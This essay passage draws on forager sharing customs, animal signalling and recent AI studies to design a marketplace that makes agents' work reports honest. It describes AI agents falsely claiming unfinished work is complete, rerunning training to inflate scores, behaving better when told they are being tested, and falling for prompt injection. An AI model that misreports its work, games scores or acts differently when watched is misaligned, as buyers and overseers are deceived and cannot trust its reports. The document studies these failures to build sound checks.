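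The preference for large game disappeared when the amounts of meat were about equal. When one man had killed a single large animal and another had killed several small ones, people expected the large-game hunter to bring more meat in future in only 16% of comparisons, and preferred him as a trekking companion in 14%. In a final task, one hunter had killed 75 small animals over 15 weeks, and another had killed ten large ones but nothing in five of those weeks. The small-game hunter had 28% more meat in total, and 49 of the 52 people chose him every time. The Aché thus valued the amount of meat and regular success over single large kills.

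Bishop and colleagues conclude that Aché hunting is better described as an index than as a costly signal. An index is a trait or result so closely tied to the underlying quality that nobody can fake it. Aché hunters all spend about the same time and effort hunting but get different amounts of meat, which a poor hunter can't fake. In the coding case, tests that pass on the buyer's own machine come close to being an index, but a well-written report does not.

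The hunters in this experiment were imaginary, so it shows what people infer from a kill but not whether they are right. Some of their inferences seem too generous. When asked which man was stronger or healthier, several people answered "the good hunter", which suggests that his success at hunting raised their opinion of him in general. An agent with a good record of repairing checkout pages could likewise be trusted too readily when it claims to be good at something else, such as security.

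### Why sharing leaves little to gain from exaggerating

Sharing puts the evidence in front of everyone whose opinion the hunter might want to influence, including those who stayed in camp.

It also limits what he could gain from a false description. His family gets a portion of the real animal, however he describes it. He can't use an exaggerated claim to put particular people in his debt if he doesn't control who gets the meat. If Gurven and Hill are right that he has some control, he can favour a relative or partner, but that person will judge the favour by the meat they receive.

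This argument is an inference from how sharing works, since none of these studies compared what hunters say about food they share with what they say about food they keep. It also leaves room for exaggeration about effort and skill, which are hard to judge from the meat. A man who stumbled on an antelope near the path could claim he had tracked it for two days, but he would gain only praise, which the Ju/'hoansi give sparingly.

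### Insulting the meat

Anthropologists use the term levelling for mocking or criticising people who put themselves above others. The best-known example is the way Ju/'hoan people complain about a hunter's kill. Tomazo, one of Lee's informants, said that a young man who kills a lot of meat starts to see himself as a chief and everyone else as his servants. He said people call the young man's meat worthless to cool his heart, because otherwise his pride would one day lead him to kill someone.

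The evidence that hunters actually insult each other's kills is weaker than the custom's fame suggests. Tanno, in *When and where did the !Kung San hunters talk the “severe joke”?*, examined Lee's 1979 book to find out how Lee knew about the custom. Lee had already made several long field trips before the Christmas when people insulted his ox. Tanno argues that if Lee had heard hunters insult each other's kills on those trips, the insults to his ox would hardly have shocked him. The book describes two hunts in detail, from preparation to bringing back the meat, and mentions no such jokes. Tanno concludes that /gaugo made up the dialogue as an example to explain the custom, and that the Ju/'hoansi rarely talk this way. That probably goes too far, since Hakekgose had heard such complaints about his own kills.

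Tanno's interest came from his fieldwork with the Mbuti and Aka of the central African forest, where he never heard a hunter's companions joke that his kill was poor. He may have missed such jokes, because he spoke to people in Swahili and Lingala rather than their own languages and could not join their spear hunts for large animals. But he knew of no other researcher who had reported these jokes there, and one had described an Mbuti hunter returning modestly after spearing a large animal. A camp may therefore be able to keep hunters modest without insulting them.

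### What people criticised in 308 conversations

Wiessner's study provides firmer evidence that the Ju/'hoansi use levelling, because she took notes on conversations as they happened. She recorded 152 conversations in Botswana in 1974 and 156 in Namibia in 1996–97, during blocks of three or four hours when more than three people were talking. Of these, 22 (7%) included praise and 171 (56%) included criticism. Only one person was praised for generosity. Wiessner explains that praise, or even a thank-you, threatens equality by suggesting that a gift is special and creates a debt.

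Much of the criticism concerned neglected relatives, stinginess or trouble-making. "Big-shot" behaviour, meaning acting as if one were above the others, made up 12% of the issues. In all 29 of these instances, at least three people joined in the criticism. They usually began by pointing out the person's weaknesses through jokes or mimicry, and became harsher if the behaviour continued. Two men ignored the jokes and faced harsh criticism over the following days. One left for several weeks after people refused to share meat with him. The other slaughtered one of his few cows and gave the meat away.

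People rated as strong were criticised about twice as often as average people, so a good reputation gave no protection. The strong also started about twice as much criticism as others, which means the figures don't simply show ordinary people restraining the powerful. Weak people, such as poor producers and social misfits, were criticised nearly as often as the strong. Wiessner attributes this to a few low-status women whom others criticised for relationships with men from neighbouring Bantu-speaking groups. Only 11 people counted as weak, so a few cases could easily have changed the result. Criticism did no lasting harm unless the offence was atrocious. Strong people usually took mockery with good humour and kept their standing.

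The target was present or within earshot in 69% of cases, and in another 21% close relatives were there to pass the message on. In the remaining 10%, people talked behind the target's back to gather support for later action. Most of this talk therefore reached the person it was about, who could answer or make amends. News of it seldom left the camp, except for matters that could affect others, such as violence, and stories that people found funny, including put-downs of big shots. A visitor might hear that a boaster had been laughed at, but not which of his neighbours were stingy.

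Severe sanctions were rare. Ostracism followed in two of the 171 cases (1%), and open refusal to share or interact in five (3%). In the most common outcome (39% of cases), the target heard the criticism and showed no reaction, though Wiessner estimates that about a third of these people later changed their behaviour. There was no visible response 63% of the time when one person complained, compared with 30% when a group did.

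Criticising people could also harm the critics. Of 124 cases of group criticism that Wiessner followed up, 18 led the target to reform visibly or promise to, and 11 had bad consequences for the critics, from strained relations to the loss of a camp member. The criticism involved everyone present only about a third of the time. People held back partly so that the target would still have enough friends to stay in camp, and she never saw anyone punished for refusing to take part.

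All these percentages are uncertain because Wiessner chose times that suited her schedule instead of sampling at random, and the villages and months differed between the two periods. One offence could lead to several conversations, so the 171 cases come from fewer offences, and a few notorious people may account for many of them. She therefore relies on description and gives little weight to her statistical tests. Her method also missed private complaints and cases where people quietly stopped helping someone.

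She had no category for false claims, which is the biggest gap in her notes for the study of honesty. Big-shot behaviour includes showing off, but a man can show off about things he really did. Her notes are therefore evidence that people restrain boasting, but not that they detect lies.

### False accusations and hidden motives

She did record one kind of false statement, accusations of faults such as greed or big-shot behaviour that the Ju/'hoansi put down to jealousy of someone's possessions. These made up about 6% of the criticism. In every case, others eventually told the accuser to be quiet and said the criticism was unfair. Accusers therefore risked a rebuke, which should discourage people from inventing charges.

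The camp could judge these accusations because possessions and sharing are easy to see, but it may sometimes have judged wrongly. In eight cases, men told women to stop stirring up trouble with jealous complaints, and Wiessner had no independent way to check whether each woman's complaint was justified. A rule that penalises false accusations can also deter true ones, especially from people with little standing.

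People were more cautious about joining complaints of neglect within families. They joined only 12 of 43, usually when the neglected person was too old or disabled to press the complaint alone. The Ju/'hoansi told Wiessner that they hesitate because they "do not know their hearts", meaning that they can't tell whether the person was selfish or had nothing to give. They left such disputes mostly to the two people involved, who knew more about them.

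A platform could make the same distinction by penalizing a coding agent for reporting a test it never ran, but leaving the customer to judge a broken promise of support.

### Reputational punishment in other societies

Other societies also punish through reputation, but forager camps may depend on it more. *Norm violations and punishments across human societies* (Garfield, Ringen and colleagues, 2023) covers punishments for adultery, rape, cowardice in war, and breaches of food and religious rules in 131 mostly non-industrial societies, using one ethnographic document for each. Reputational punishment appeared in 25% of the documents, physical punishment in 38%, fines and other material penalties in 35%, and execution in 34%.

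The researchers had expected reputational punishment to be more common in larger and more unequal societies, where losing a good name should do more harm. Evidence of it was instead associated with egalitarian societies, and also with those that don't store food. Material punishment was more common where people did store food. This makes sense if an offender must own something to be fined, while a forager who depends on daily sharing has the most to lose when others think badly of him.

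The 25% figure is probably too low. People don't usually gossip in front of an anthropologist, and longer documents contained more evidence of every kind of punishment, which suggests the shorter ones left some out. The study did not cover punishment for lying, so it can't show how societies differ in punishing it.

### What a designer can take from the camps

The most useful practice to copy is rewarding agents for what they deliver rather than what they report. A platform could release the coding agent's fee when the retailer's tests pass, regardless of how the agent words its report. It could also give a long run of small, confirmed jobs more weight than one spectacular success, as the Aché did with hunters. When someone complains about an agent, the platform could send the complaint to the agent's operator and allow a reply. Replying should be safer than in a camp, where four of the eight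 people who defended themselves against criticism ended up in a fight.

Modesty is a poor rule to copy, because a purchasing agent choosing between strangers needs each of them to state its abilities as exactly as it can. If a platform penalised every agent that rated itself highly, good agents would learn to understate their abilities, and buyers could no longer tell them from mediocre ones. The platform should instead penalise any gap between an agent's claims and its results, whether the agent claimed too much or too little.

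Mockery also works on a hunter because he has to keep living with the people who laugh at him. A coding agent has no such stake in what a purchasing agent thinks of it, and its operator will care only if criticism leads to lost money or customers.

Nor can the camps tell a designer how much checking is enough, because the studies give no count of hunters' false claims.

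## Finding out which agent reports are false, and how often

A platform for AI agents can keep every report and compare a sample with the finished work, so it can produce the count of false reports that the forager studies lack. Without that count, its designer can't tell how serious the problem is or whether a new penalty has made any difference.

### Checking a random sample

The designer should start with one kind of report, such as a coding agent's statement that a repair is finished. Checking other kinds requires different evidence, so a single score for all kinds would be hard to interpret.

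The reports to check should be picked at random, not from complaints. Yang and colleagues got their figure of 37% by drawing 500 coding sessions at random and taking one report from each where they could. Excluding messages that were not clearly reports of work left 435. One researcher compared each claim with the agent's records, and a second verified the result.

They also needed rules for hard cases. They did not judge a claim unfaithful just because a test was missing. For example, they accepted one agent's claim that an installation command had created a file, because the file had not existed before, the command had succeeded, and the command normally creates that file. If the evidence was missing, they left the claim undecided. A platform should publish how many claims it leaves undecided, since an agent with something to hide could write reports that nobody can check.

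The designer must also choose between counting reports and counting claims. The sampled reports contained an average of nearly six checkable claims, and the paper's detection figures imply that about one claim in five was unfaithful. A platform that counts flawed reports will favour agents that write short reports, because these contain fewer claims that could be unfaithful.

### A worked example

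Suppose a platform randomly samples 200 reports from its coding agents and tests the repair each one describes. The agent claims success in 150 of the reports and admits failure in the other 50.

| | Repair works | Repair does not work |
|---|---|---|
| Agent claims success | 138 | 12 |
| Agent admits failure | 3 | 47 |

A buyer who believes a claim of success will be wrong 12 times in 150, or 8% of the time. Those 12 false claims came from 59 failed repairs, so agents reported 20% of their failures as successes. A buyer deciding whether to trust a claim of success needs the 8% figure, because the 20% figure only covers repairs already known to have failed.

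The platform needs to count false admissions of failure separately. Here, 3 of 50 admissions were false, or 6%. These can also cost the buyer money, because the buyer may pay someone else to redo a working repair. If the platform reported only that 15 of 200 reports were wrong, it would miss an agent that had reduced its false claims of success by admitting failure whenever it was unsure.

The 8% is an estimate from a sample. The Wilson interval, a standard way of expressing the uncertainty in a proportion, is

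(p + z²/2n ± z√(p(1 − p)/n + z²/4n²)) / (1 + z²/n)

where p is the observed rate, n is the number of claims checked, and z is 1.96 for 95% confidence. With p = 0.08 and n = 150, the interval runs from 4.6% to 13.5%. If the platform's agents claim success 10,000 times a month, between 460 and 1,350 of those claims are probably false.

An interval this wide makes it hard to compare agents. An agent with 6 false claims in 150 has half the observed rate of one with 12, but chance could easily produce that gap. To estimate a rate of 8% to within two percentage points, the platform would have to check about 700 claims of success. The formula is also valid only if the reports are independent. If one operator's agents made 10 of the 12 false claims, the platform has learned much more about that operator than about the others.

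### Why unchecked reports may be worse

The interval accounts for random variation in which reports are checked, but not for agents that behave better when they expect a check. Claude Fable 5.2, one of the strongest public models in late 2026, appears to do this. In *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness*, the pseudonymous researcher peralice (2026) gave it a task designed to tempt it into a forbidden shortcut. It took the shortcut in 34% of runs, but in only 7% when the first line of the prompt described the environment as part of a benchmark measuring agent behaviour. The same line barely affected the previous version, Fable 5.1, whose rate went from 57% to 53%.

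This was a couple of days' work on one task, and it measured shortcuts rather than false reports. But if observation reduced false claims by the same factor, a rate of 8% among checked reports would mean a rate of nearly 40% among unchecked ones. A platform can reduce this risk by choosing which jobs to check after the agents have filed their reports, and by never announcing a test.

The check can also miss false reports. peralice at first thought the automatic grader had wrongly accused Fable 5.2 of cheating, because the model's account of its solutions sounded innocent. But the numbers in the account were slightly different from those in the code, and the difference changed what the solution did. If a check catches only 87% of false claims and the platform found 12, there were probably about 14 in total.

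### Who can do the checking

Checking hundreds of reports by hand is slow, so a designer may want a language model to do it. Advani (2026), in *From Confident Closing to Silent Failure*, tested five models as judges of simulated customer-service conversations. A database showed whether each agent had made the booking or paid the refund. The best judge rated a genuine success as more likely to be complete than a false claim of success in only 64% of pairs, when guessing would give 50%. Giving the judges the full task specification did not help.

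A simple program that learned which words and phrases go with false claims did better than the judges. When each method could send 10% of conversations to a human reviewer, the program caught 72% of the false claims and the best judge caught 13%. But half of the program's alarms were false, and it did much worse when Advani trained it on airline conversations and tested it on retail ones, or the reverse.

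Those judges, which included GPT-4o and Claude Sonnet 4.5, are now old. Yang and colleagues built a newer detector on OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, gave it the agent's command records, and told it to look for the kinds of false claim they had catalogued. It found 87% of the unfaithful claims, and 91% of the claims it flagged were unfaithful. When they gave the same model the same records but asked only whether the report contained any unfaithful claims, it found 60%, and 79% of the claims it flagged were unfaithful. Much of the improvement therefore came from telling the model what to look for.

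Records don't help a judge that can't inspect the product. *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation*, from the Center for AI Safety, describes a model that delivered a faked picture of a 3D design. A judge could catch the fake only by opening the project and examining the shapes, so an AI judge that can't reliably operate the software can't be counted on to catch it. It is safest for people to label the random sample, and for the platform to test any automatic detector against their labels before using it on the remaining reports.

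### Telling a lie from a mistake

A false report may be an honest mistake, in which case the agent needs to test more carefully. If the agent knew the report was false, the platform has to change what the agent gains from making it.

One way to detect false reports is to ask the agent again when it has nothing to gain from lying. In the MASK benchmark, Ren and colleagues put a model in a situation that rewards a false statement, then ask for its belief on the same point without the pressure. If the two answers conflict, the model lied. If it gives the same false answer both times, it was probably mistaken. *Depth-Wise Activation Steering for Honest Language Models* (2025) lists six kinds of test among the benchmark's more than 1,500 examples, including one where the model has to supply false statistics and one that checks whether it repeats something false it has already said.

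A platform could adapt this for the coding agent. Once the fee is settled, it could give the agent's command records to a fresh copy of the same model and ask whether the tests passed. If the copy repeatedly answers no, the original agent could have said so too. If the copy answers yes, the original agent probably misread the output. The platform should not treat a confession from the original agent as proof, because models sometimes agree with whoever accuses them.

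MASK skips the question about what a model believes when the prompt has already given the model the facts. That question is also unnecessary for an agent's reports about its own conduct, since the commands it ran and their results are in the text it has been working from.

A case from the research group Epoch AI shows how records can help. *We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026) describes a pilot experiment in which GPT-6 Astra had to test other models. The agent set their text limit so low that 22% of runs returned no answer, then reported these failures as a key finding about the models' abilities. This looks like a mistake, since the agent apparently thought the result was real.

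Owen and Bye (2026), in *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?*, had Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol try to invent a better method of training language models. Both struggled, and both repeated nearly identical training runs to raise their scores by luck. In its record, Fable 5 described the reruns as "purely to fish for better checkpoints". Its write-up mentioned them only in passing, and Sol's did not mention them at all. Both agents' records showed that they knew the reruns would inflate their scores. Owen and Bye leave open whether this was deliberate cheating, confusion or incoherent behaviour, but either write-up would have given readers a false belief that the agent knew enough to correct.

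### How often agents claim unfinished work is complete

The most detailed figures come from Smyth, Mantilla-Ramos and colleagues (2026), in *Quantifying Overclaiming Propensity in Frontier LLM Agents*. They gave 12 models five review jobs, such as auditing the security of a billing service or vetting a collection of mathematical proofs. Each collection of files was small enough for every model to read in full. The researchers counted a file as read if even one line found only in that file appeared in the agent's working text. A judge model then used the agent's report and the list of unread files to decide whether the report had disclosed the gap. This task was easier than the one Advani's judges failed at, because the judge did not have to work out what the agent had done.

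Agents left at least one file unread in 67.9% of 1,140 runs. Their reports on those incomplete reviews differed between models:

| Model | Incomplete reviews | Falsely claimed to be complete | Did not mention the gap | Admitted the gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 61 of 100 | 59% | 0% | 41% |
| Claude Fable 5 | 53 of 100 | 74% | 2% | 25% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 59 of 100 | 58% | 37% | 5% |
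| Grok-4.6 | 82 of 100 | 10% | 66% | 24% |
| All 12 models | 774 of 1,140 | 53% | 28% | 20% |

A platform that penalised only explicit false statements would rate Grok-4.6 as the most honest of the 12 models, although about three quarters of its incomplete reviews misled the reader. When a buyer has asked for the whole job, an agent's failure to mention unfinished work therefore needs to count as a false report.

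The false claims also hid defects that the researchers had planted in the files. Agents that falsely claimed a complete review missed 58% of the defects, compared with 32% for agents that had opened every file. Agents that admitted a gap in their review missed even more, 77%, but their readers knew that the review was unfinished.

In a second experiment with six of the models, Smyth and colleagues required agents to share the work with subagents, helper agents that they direct. More reviews were complete than before, but agents still failed to disclose the gap in 83% to 100% of the incomplete ones, depending on the model.

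Readers can't assume these rates hold for all agent work. The researchers made the jobs long and demanding, partly because simpler ones did not reliably produce the behaviour, and refined the jobs mainly by testing them on Claude Opus. Anthropic and OpenAI have since replaced the Claude and GPT models tested. OpenAI had earlier tried to reduce false claims by rewarding models for admitting failure, yet its GPT-5.6 models still misled readers in 94% of their incomplete reviews.

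Advani found that customer-service agents falsely claimed success in 45% of failed airline tasks and 47% of failed retail tasks, but only 3% of failed telecom tasks. The telecom customer, simulated by another program, could check the phone line or device itself. This supports giving buyers a way to check agents' work, but the evidence comes from only one setting with 15 false claims, and telecom tasks may differ in other ways.

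The buyer's risk was lower than these percentages because most tasks succeeded. If agents reported every success as a success, about 11% of their success claims were false in the airline tasks, 12% in retail and 0.4% in telecom. Newer models have since replaced all of those tested, which included Claude Opus 4.5 and GPT-5.2.

Advani also examined even older models doing tasks in personal apps, where agents recorded success or failure at the end. Two of the four agent designs recorded success every time they finished, so their reports gave no information about which finished tasks had succeeded, even if the reports were usually true.

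There is little evidence on the newest models. peralice tentatively found that Fable 5.2 lied about its work and overclaimed roughly as much as Claude Opus 5.5, even though it took far fewer of the obvious shortcuts. A platform should therefore measure how often the agents it hosts make false reports, and measure again whenever an operator changes an agent's model.

### Agents as judges of their own work

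Some agents may send false reports because they overrate their own work. In *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, Hong (2026) gave six recent models tasks from Epoch AI's own work and graded the results by hand against the standard for employees. No model met that standard on any task. Fable 5.2 averaged 82% and GPT-6.2 Astra 65%, although the two roughly tie on Epoch's index of benchmark scores. The models also preferred their own output to better human work. This is one of the few results here about current models.

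*Do LLM Evaluators Prefer Themselves for a Reason?* (Chen, Wei and colleagues, 2025) points out that a model that prefers its own work may be right that it is better. Earlier studies could not tell whether it was, because they mostly used tasks where quality is a matter of taste. A fair test needs questions with checkable answers, or pairs of answers that are equally good. A study of 20 models by Jinming Yang and others, reported in Tech Times' *When AI Grades AI* (2026), found that greater capability does not reduce models' bias toward their own work and can make it worse.

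Designers can easily overlook the bias when they test a reviewing agent. *Self-Attribution Bias: When AI Monitors Go Easy on Themselves* reports that models rated correct code above faulty code in 99% of pairs when judging a fixed set from another source, but in 89% when they had just written the code themselves. A platform that tests a reviewer on stock examples will therefore overestimate how well the reviewer checks its own work. The retailer's agent could also be too lenient if it runs on the same model as the coding agent.

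### How listeners respond to false claims

A false report does more damage if listeners act on it. Researchers can observe this directly in *Magentic Marketplace* (2025), a simulated market from Microsoft in which some agents act for customers and others for businesses. The agents search, ask questions, negotiate and pay. The researchers had some businesses make false claims, such as invented awards and customer reviews. Others used prompt injection, text written to override the instructions of the agent that reads it.

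The customers' responses to manipulation depended on the model. Claude Sonnet 4 resisted all of it, while GPT-4o sent all its payments to the manipulating business under prompt injection. Two small open models also paid more to businesses with fake credentials or reviews. All the models tended to accept the first offer they received, which made a fast reply 10 to 30 times as valuable to a business as better quality. A customer that stops at the first offer has no other offers to compare a false claim with. Newer models have long since replaced these, and the customers and businesses were synthetic, so the experiment is better evidence of what can go wrong than of how often it would happen now.

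Confident wording can mislead a listener even without invented facts. When Advani compared false claims of success with honest admissions of failure, judges rated the job with the false claim as more complete in 70% to 82% of pairs, though both jobs had failed. A platform that paid agents according to such judges' ratings would reward them for hiding their failures.

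## Making an honest report pay better than a false one

A coding agent can write "all tests pass" as easily when the claim is false as when it is true. Economists call such a message cheap talk. A listener can believe cheap talk if the speaker gains nothing by misleading the listener. For example, the coding agent has no reason to lie about which file holds the repaired code, because a wrong answer would only delay its fee. But it gains if the buyer wrongly believes that the repair works.

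*Cheap Talk, Empty Promise* (2026) tested language models in games where players publicly announce what they will do and then choose. For example, a model might read that three other players have each announced a catch of five fish, and then decide how many fish to catch. Leading models readily broke their public promises when it served their interests.

### The peacock and the sparrow

Biologists have long asked why animals don't bluff more often. In the 1970s Amotz Zahavi proposed that a peacock's tail is believable because it is a handicap that only a healthy male can bear. Alan Grafen later put a version of this idea into a mathematical model of costly signaling, in which a larger display lowers every male's chance of survival, but a weak male's proportionally more.

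A male sparrow's black bib shows how well he fights. A large bib takes almost no resources to grow, but other sparrows attack birds whose bibs exaggerate their fighting ability. In *Cost and conflict in animal signals and human language*, Lachmann, Számadó and Bergstrom (2001) argue that whether a signal is costly, meaning that it burdens the sender, depends partly on whether the receiver can check it. A sparrow can test a rival by moving closer or starting a fight, but a peahen can't inspect a male's genes before mating. They predict that signals will burden the sender little where the two sides want the same thing or the receiver can verify the message, and will be costly elsewhere. Among people, they expect costly signals in one-time meetings, for claims nobody can verify, and when the gain from a lie would exceed the loss from any punishment.

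An agent could send a costly signal by doing a trial job for free, since only a good agent would recover the expense from later work. But every honest newcomer would have to bear that expense, and the trial would show only that the agent can do the job, not that its next report will be true.

Lachmann and colleagues also show why penalties on individual words can't keep language honest. A man might ask a relative for food by naming "goat", "rabbit" or "apple" and then a number. If the penalty for saying "two" is large enough to stop him from asking for two goats when he needs one, it is too large for anyone who wants two apples. The penalty has to depend on the whole sentence, so the listener has to impose it after understanding what the speaker said. A platform would have the same problem if it charged agents for each use of "fully tested". A fee high enough to prevent lies about large jobs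 would stop honest agents from using the phrase on small ones.

### Wasps with painted faces

Experiments on paper wasps show this kind of punishment. *Polistes dominulus* queens have black markings on their faces, and better fighters have more broken patterns. The markings do not obviously burden the wasp. Science News' *Paper wasps object to dishonest face spots* describes a 2004 experiment in which Elizabeth Tibbetts and James Dale altered the markings with model-aeroplane paint. Paint that preserved a wasp's natural pattern did not aggravate fights, so rivals were not reacting to the paint itself.

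Tibbetts and Izzo (2010), in *Social Punishment of Dishonest Signalers Caused by Mismatch between Signal and Behavior*, then investigated how a rival recognises a cheat. They painted some queens to look like stronger fighters, gave some a hormone treatment that made them behave more dominantly, and did both to others. Each treated queen spent two hours with an untreated stranger of almost the same weight. There were 81 pairs, about 20 for each combination:

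| Face | Behaviour | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| Natural | Natural | Little aggression, stable ranks |
| Stronger | Natural | More attacks from the rival, unstable ranks |
| Natural | More dominant | Little aggression, but often no settled rank |
| Stronger | More dominant | Little aggression, stable ranks |

The rivals were evidently responding to the mismatch, since queens with both treatments fared as well as untreated ones.

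Tibbetts and Izzo suggest that a wasp attacks a cheat out of self-interest, even though attacking takes effort. A wasp that looks strong but acts weak may be beatable, and its rival can win a higher rank by finding out. This remains an interpretation, because Tibbetts and Izzo could not measure what the wasps perceived. In brief contests over something of little value, wasps tend to trust the face without testing it.

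A buyer's agent that reruns the tests is in a similar position to the rival. It reruns them to get working code, and doing so also exposes a false report. On a very small purchase, it may skip testing, as the wasps do.

### What a liar stands to lose

Lachmann and colleagues illustrate the logic with an extreme case in which an animal can signal any quality up to its true one without harm, but dies if it signals a higher one. Every animal then signals its true quality. The penalty keeps the signals honest even though no animal ever incurs it.

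Számadó, Zachar and colleagues (2023), in *Honesty in signalling games is maintained by trade-offs rather than costs*, extend this result to a much wider class of models. In the simpler version, a signaller asks for an amount z of something the receiver controls, such as food. Let B(z) be the benefit of getting that amount and T(z) the effect of the signal itself on the signaller's fitness. If the receiver does best by giving ẑ, the signaller will ask for exactly that much when

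B′(ẑ) + T′(ẑ) = 0 and B″(ẑ) + T″(ẑ) < 0

The first condition means that asking for slightly more or less brings no immediate gain. The second makes ẑ a peak, so the signaller does worse by moving away from it in either direction. T(ẑ), the effect of the honest signal itself, appears in neither condition, so the signal can harm its sender, have no effect, or even benefit its sender, whatever the receiver does.

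Számadó and colleagues conclude that biologists should abandon the handicap principle and study the trade-offs that a dishonest signaller would face. They cite evidence that peacocks with longer trains take off faster. The model shows that an honest outcome can be stable, but not that animals will reach it. Stable dishonest outcomes may also exist.

A platform therefore needs to ensure that agents lose more than they gain by making false claims, but it doesn't need to make honest agents spend money to prove themselves.

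### How often a platform has to check

Suppose the coding agent has failed to repair the checkout page and knows it. It can admit failure and lose r, or claim success. If nobody checks the claim, it gains g. If the buyer checks and finds the claim false, it loses L. With a check rate of q, a false claim is worth an average of

(1 − q)g − qL

Admitting failure is worth −r. Honesty pays at least as well when −r ≥ (1 − q)g − qL, which rearranges to

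q ≥ (g + r) / (g + L)

Most of L is future business. Let π be the agent's profit per period, and let s be the share of future partners who hear about the lie and refuse to deal with the agent. Let δ be the weight the agent gives to the next period compared with the present one. At δ = 0.95, a dollar next period is worth 95 cents now. The agent loses sπ in every later period, so

L = sπ(δ + δ² + δ³ + …) = s·δπ/(1 − δ)

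With g = 10 and π = 2, the minimum check rates are:

| Situation | δ | s | r | L | Minimum check rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Half of future partners hear | 0.95 | 0.5 | 0 | 19 | 34% |
| All of them hear | 0.95 | 1 | 0 | 38 | 21% |
| Half hear, and admitting failure is costly | 0.95 | 0.5 | 3 | 19 | 45% |
| Half hear, and the agent cares little about the future | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0 | 1 | 91% |

Spreading the news to all partners cuts the necessary checking by more than a third. An agent that will never trade again has L = 0, so the buyer would have to check everything. The buyer would also have to check nearly everything if the agent's operator can restart it under a free new name.

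These rates assume that a check always exposes a false claim. If it does so only 87% of the time, the 34% rises to 40%.

*Toward Explanatory Equilibrium* (2026) derives almost the same condition for language-model agents, but includes the effort of writing each kind of report. The printed inequality swaps the two effort terms, so it wrongly requires more checking when a lie takes more effort. In the corrected version, the chance of detection times (g + L) must be at least g plus the effort of writing the honest report minus the effort of writing the false one. An agent that must supply a full command log with each claim has more to fake if it lies, so the platform can check it less often.

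The condition also assumes that an agent can't lower q by changing its wording. If a platform checks only claims of complete success, for example, its agents have a reason to write "almost complete". Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026) studied a similar problem in *How the Audit Rule Shapes Faithful Factor Explanations in LLMs*. They asked models to rate how much each part of a question had influenced their answers. A checker could test only some of the parts and concentrated on those the model had rated as important. The tests were noisy, so even an accurate rating could lose points. A simulated agent that maximised its score therefore rated 37% of the parts at zero to avoid the tests. When the checker spread 10% of its tests evenly across all the parts, about 98% of the ratings were truthful.

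### Why punishing failure encourages lying

In the table, a loss of 3 for admitting failure raises the minimum check rate from 34% to 45%. If a buyer treats an admitted failure like a lie, dropping the agent and telling just as many others, then r equals L. The minimum check rate is then 100%, because the agent loses as much by admitting failure as by being caught lying, so any chance of avoiding a check makes lying the better choice.

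In one test in *DecepEval* (2026), a coding agent under pressure to deliver read a warning that honestly reporting unmodified code would immediately lower its evaluation. The agent reported deceptively. In all three kinds of task, agents deceived more often with such pressure than without it. This test combined urgency with the threatened penalty, so it does not show how much the penalty contributed.

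A platform can't reduce r to zero, since buyers will reasonably prefer agents that fail less often. But it can keep separate records of ability and honesty, and count an admitted failure only against ability. It could also pay a small fee for a prompt admission, which makes r negative. In the example where half the partners hear, a fee of 2 lowers the minimum check rate to 28%. However, some agents may accept jobs they can't do to collect the fee.

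### Graded penalties and recovery

The Ju/'hoansi usually begin with jokes and become harsher only if the person carries on. Platforms also have reason to start with mild penalties, because if every false claim leads to exclusion, an agent that has exaggerated one result loses nothing more by inventing the rest.

Checks are also sometimes wrong, and when listeners impose the penalties, they penalize a claimant for what they think it said. Lachmann and colleagues show that such errors cause honest claimants substantial losses. Suppose one check in 20 wrongly condemns a true report. With q at 34% and L at 19, an honest agent loses an average of 0.33 per report. If it files one report per period, that is about a sixth of its profit.

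Yang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Paying for Honesty Without Knowing the Truth*, designed a penalty that allows for mistakes. Their simulated marketplace has 30 competing merchants, and language models write the product listings. The platform never learns whether a listing is true and sees only complaints, some of them from satisfied customers who complain in error. After each round, a merchant's reputation falls by

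c(1 + λR) × max(0, D − τ)

R is the merchant's reputation from 0 to 1, D is its complaint rate, and τ is the complaint rate the platform forgives. The other two parameters set the severity. With τ at about 7.5%, somewhat above the rate of mistaken complaints, honest merchants kept all their sales. Without this allowance, they kept 89%.

Yang, Wang and colleagues set λ at about 3.6, which makes the penalty for an excess complaint 4.6 times as large for a fully trusted merchant as for one with no reputation. They assume that customers check trusted merchants' claims less closely, so each complaint about a trusted merchant probably stands for more false claims. The usual practice is the opposite, to be lenient with a first offender who has a good record.

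Their merchants also regain part of their lost reputation each round. A permanently excluded agent has no reason to behave well, and its operator has a strong reason to restart it under another name. But recovery weakens the deterrent, so a platform that lets agents recover sooner has to check more reports. If partners who hear of a lie refuse to deal with the agent for 20 periods instead of forever, L falls from 19 to about 12 and the minimum check rate rises from 34% to 45%.

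### Credit for confession

Agents could also get credit for correcting their own reports. An agent that withdraws a false claim might have to return the fee but keep its good record. It must withdraw the claim before it learns whether the platform will check that report. Otherwise, it can claim success every time and confess only when it is about to be caught, so checking will no longer deter it.

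OpenAI has tried something similar in training. *How confessions can keep language models honest* (2025) describes a version of GPT-5 Thinking that writes a confession after its main answer. The confession lists the instructions the answer should have followed and reports whether it followed them, along with any doubts. Another model scores the confession for honesty alone, and this score never affects the reward for the main answer. A model that cheated therefore keeps the reward it got by cheating and gets a further reward for admitting it. In *Why We Are Excited About Confessions* (2026), Barak, Wu and colleagues compare this to a tip line where culprits can turn themselves in, collect the reward and keep the loot.

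In tests designed to provoke misbehaviour, the model broke instructions and failed to confess in an average of 4.4% of cases. OpenAI defines this figure as a share of all answers, including those where the model did nothing wrong, so the share of misbehaviour that went unconfessed must be higher.

Barak and colleagues use a hard programming task to explain why a model that cheats may still confess honestly. An honest attempt at the task has a 10% chance of passing, and a trick has a 50% chance of fooling the scoring model, so the trick earns more reward. In the confession, another lie might again work half the time, but the model can instead show exactly how it cheated. That is easy to verify, so it should be accepted more than half the time.

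One test of this used a scoring model that was bad at counting words. The model being trained was asked for sentences of 12 and 18 words in turn, and it learned to write "(12)" after sentences of other lengths. The scoring model accepted these labels. The same scoring model judged the confessions, but they still became more accurate during training, until the trained model confessed to nearly all its failures.

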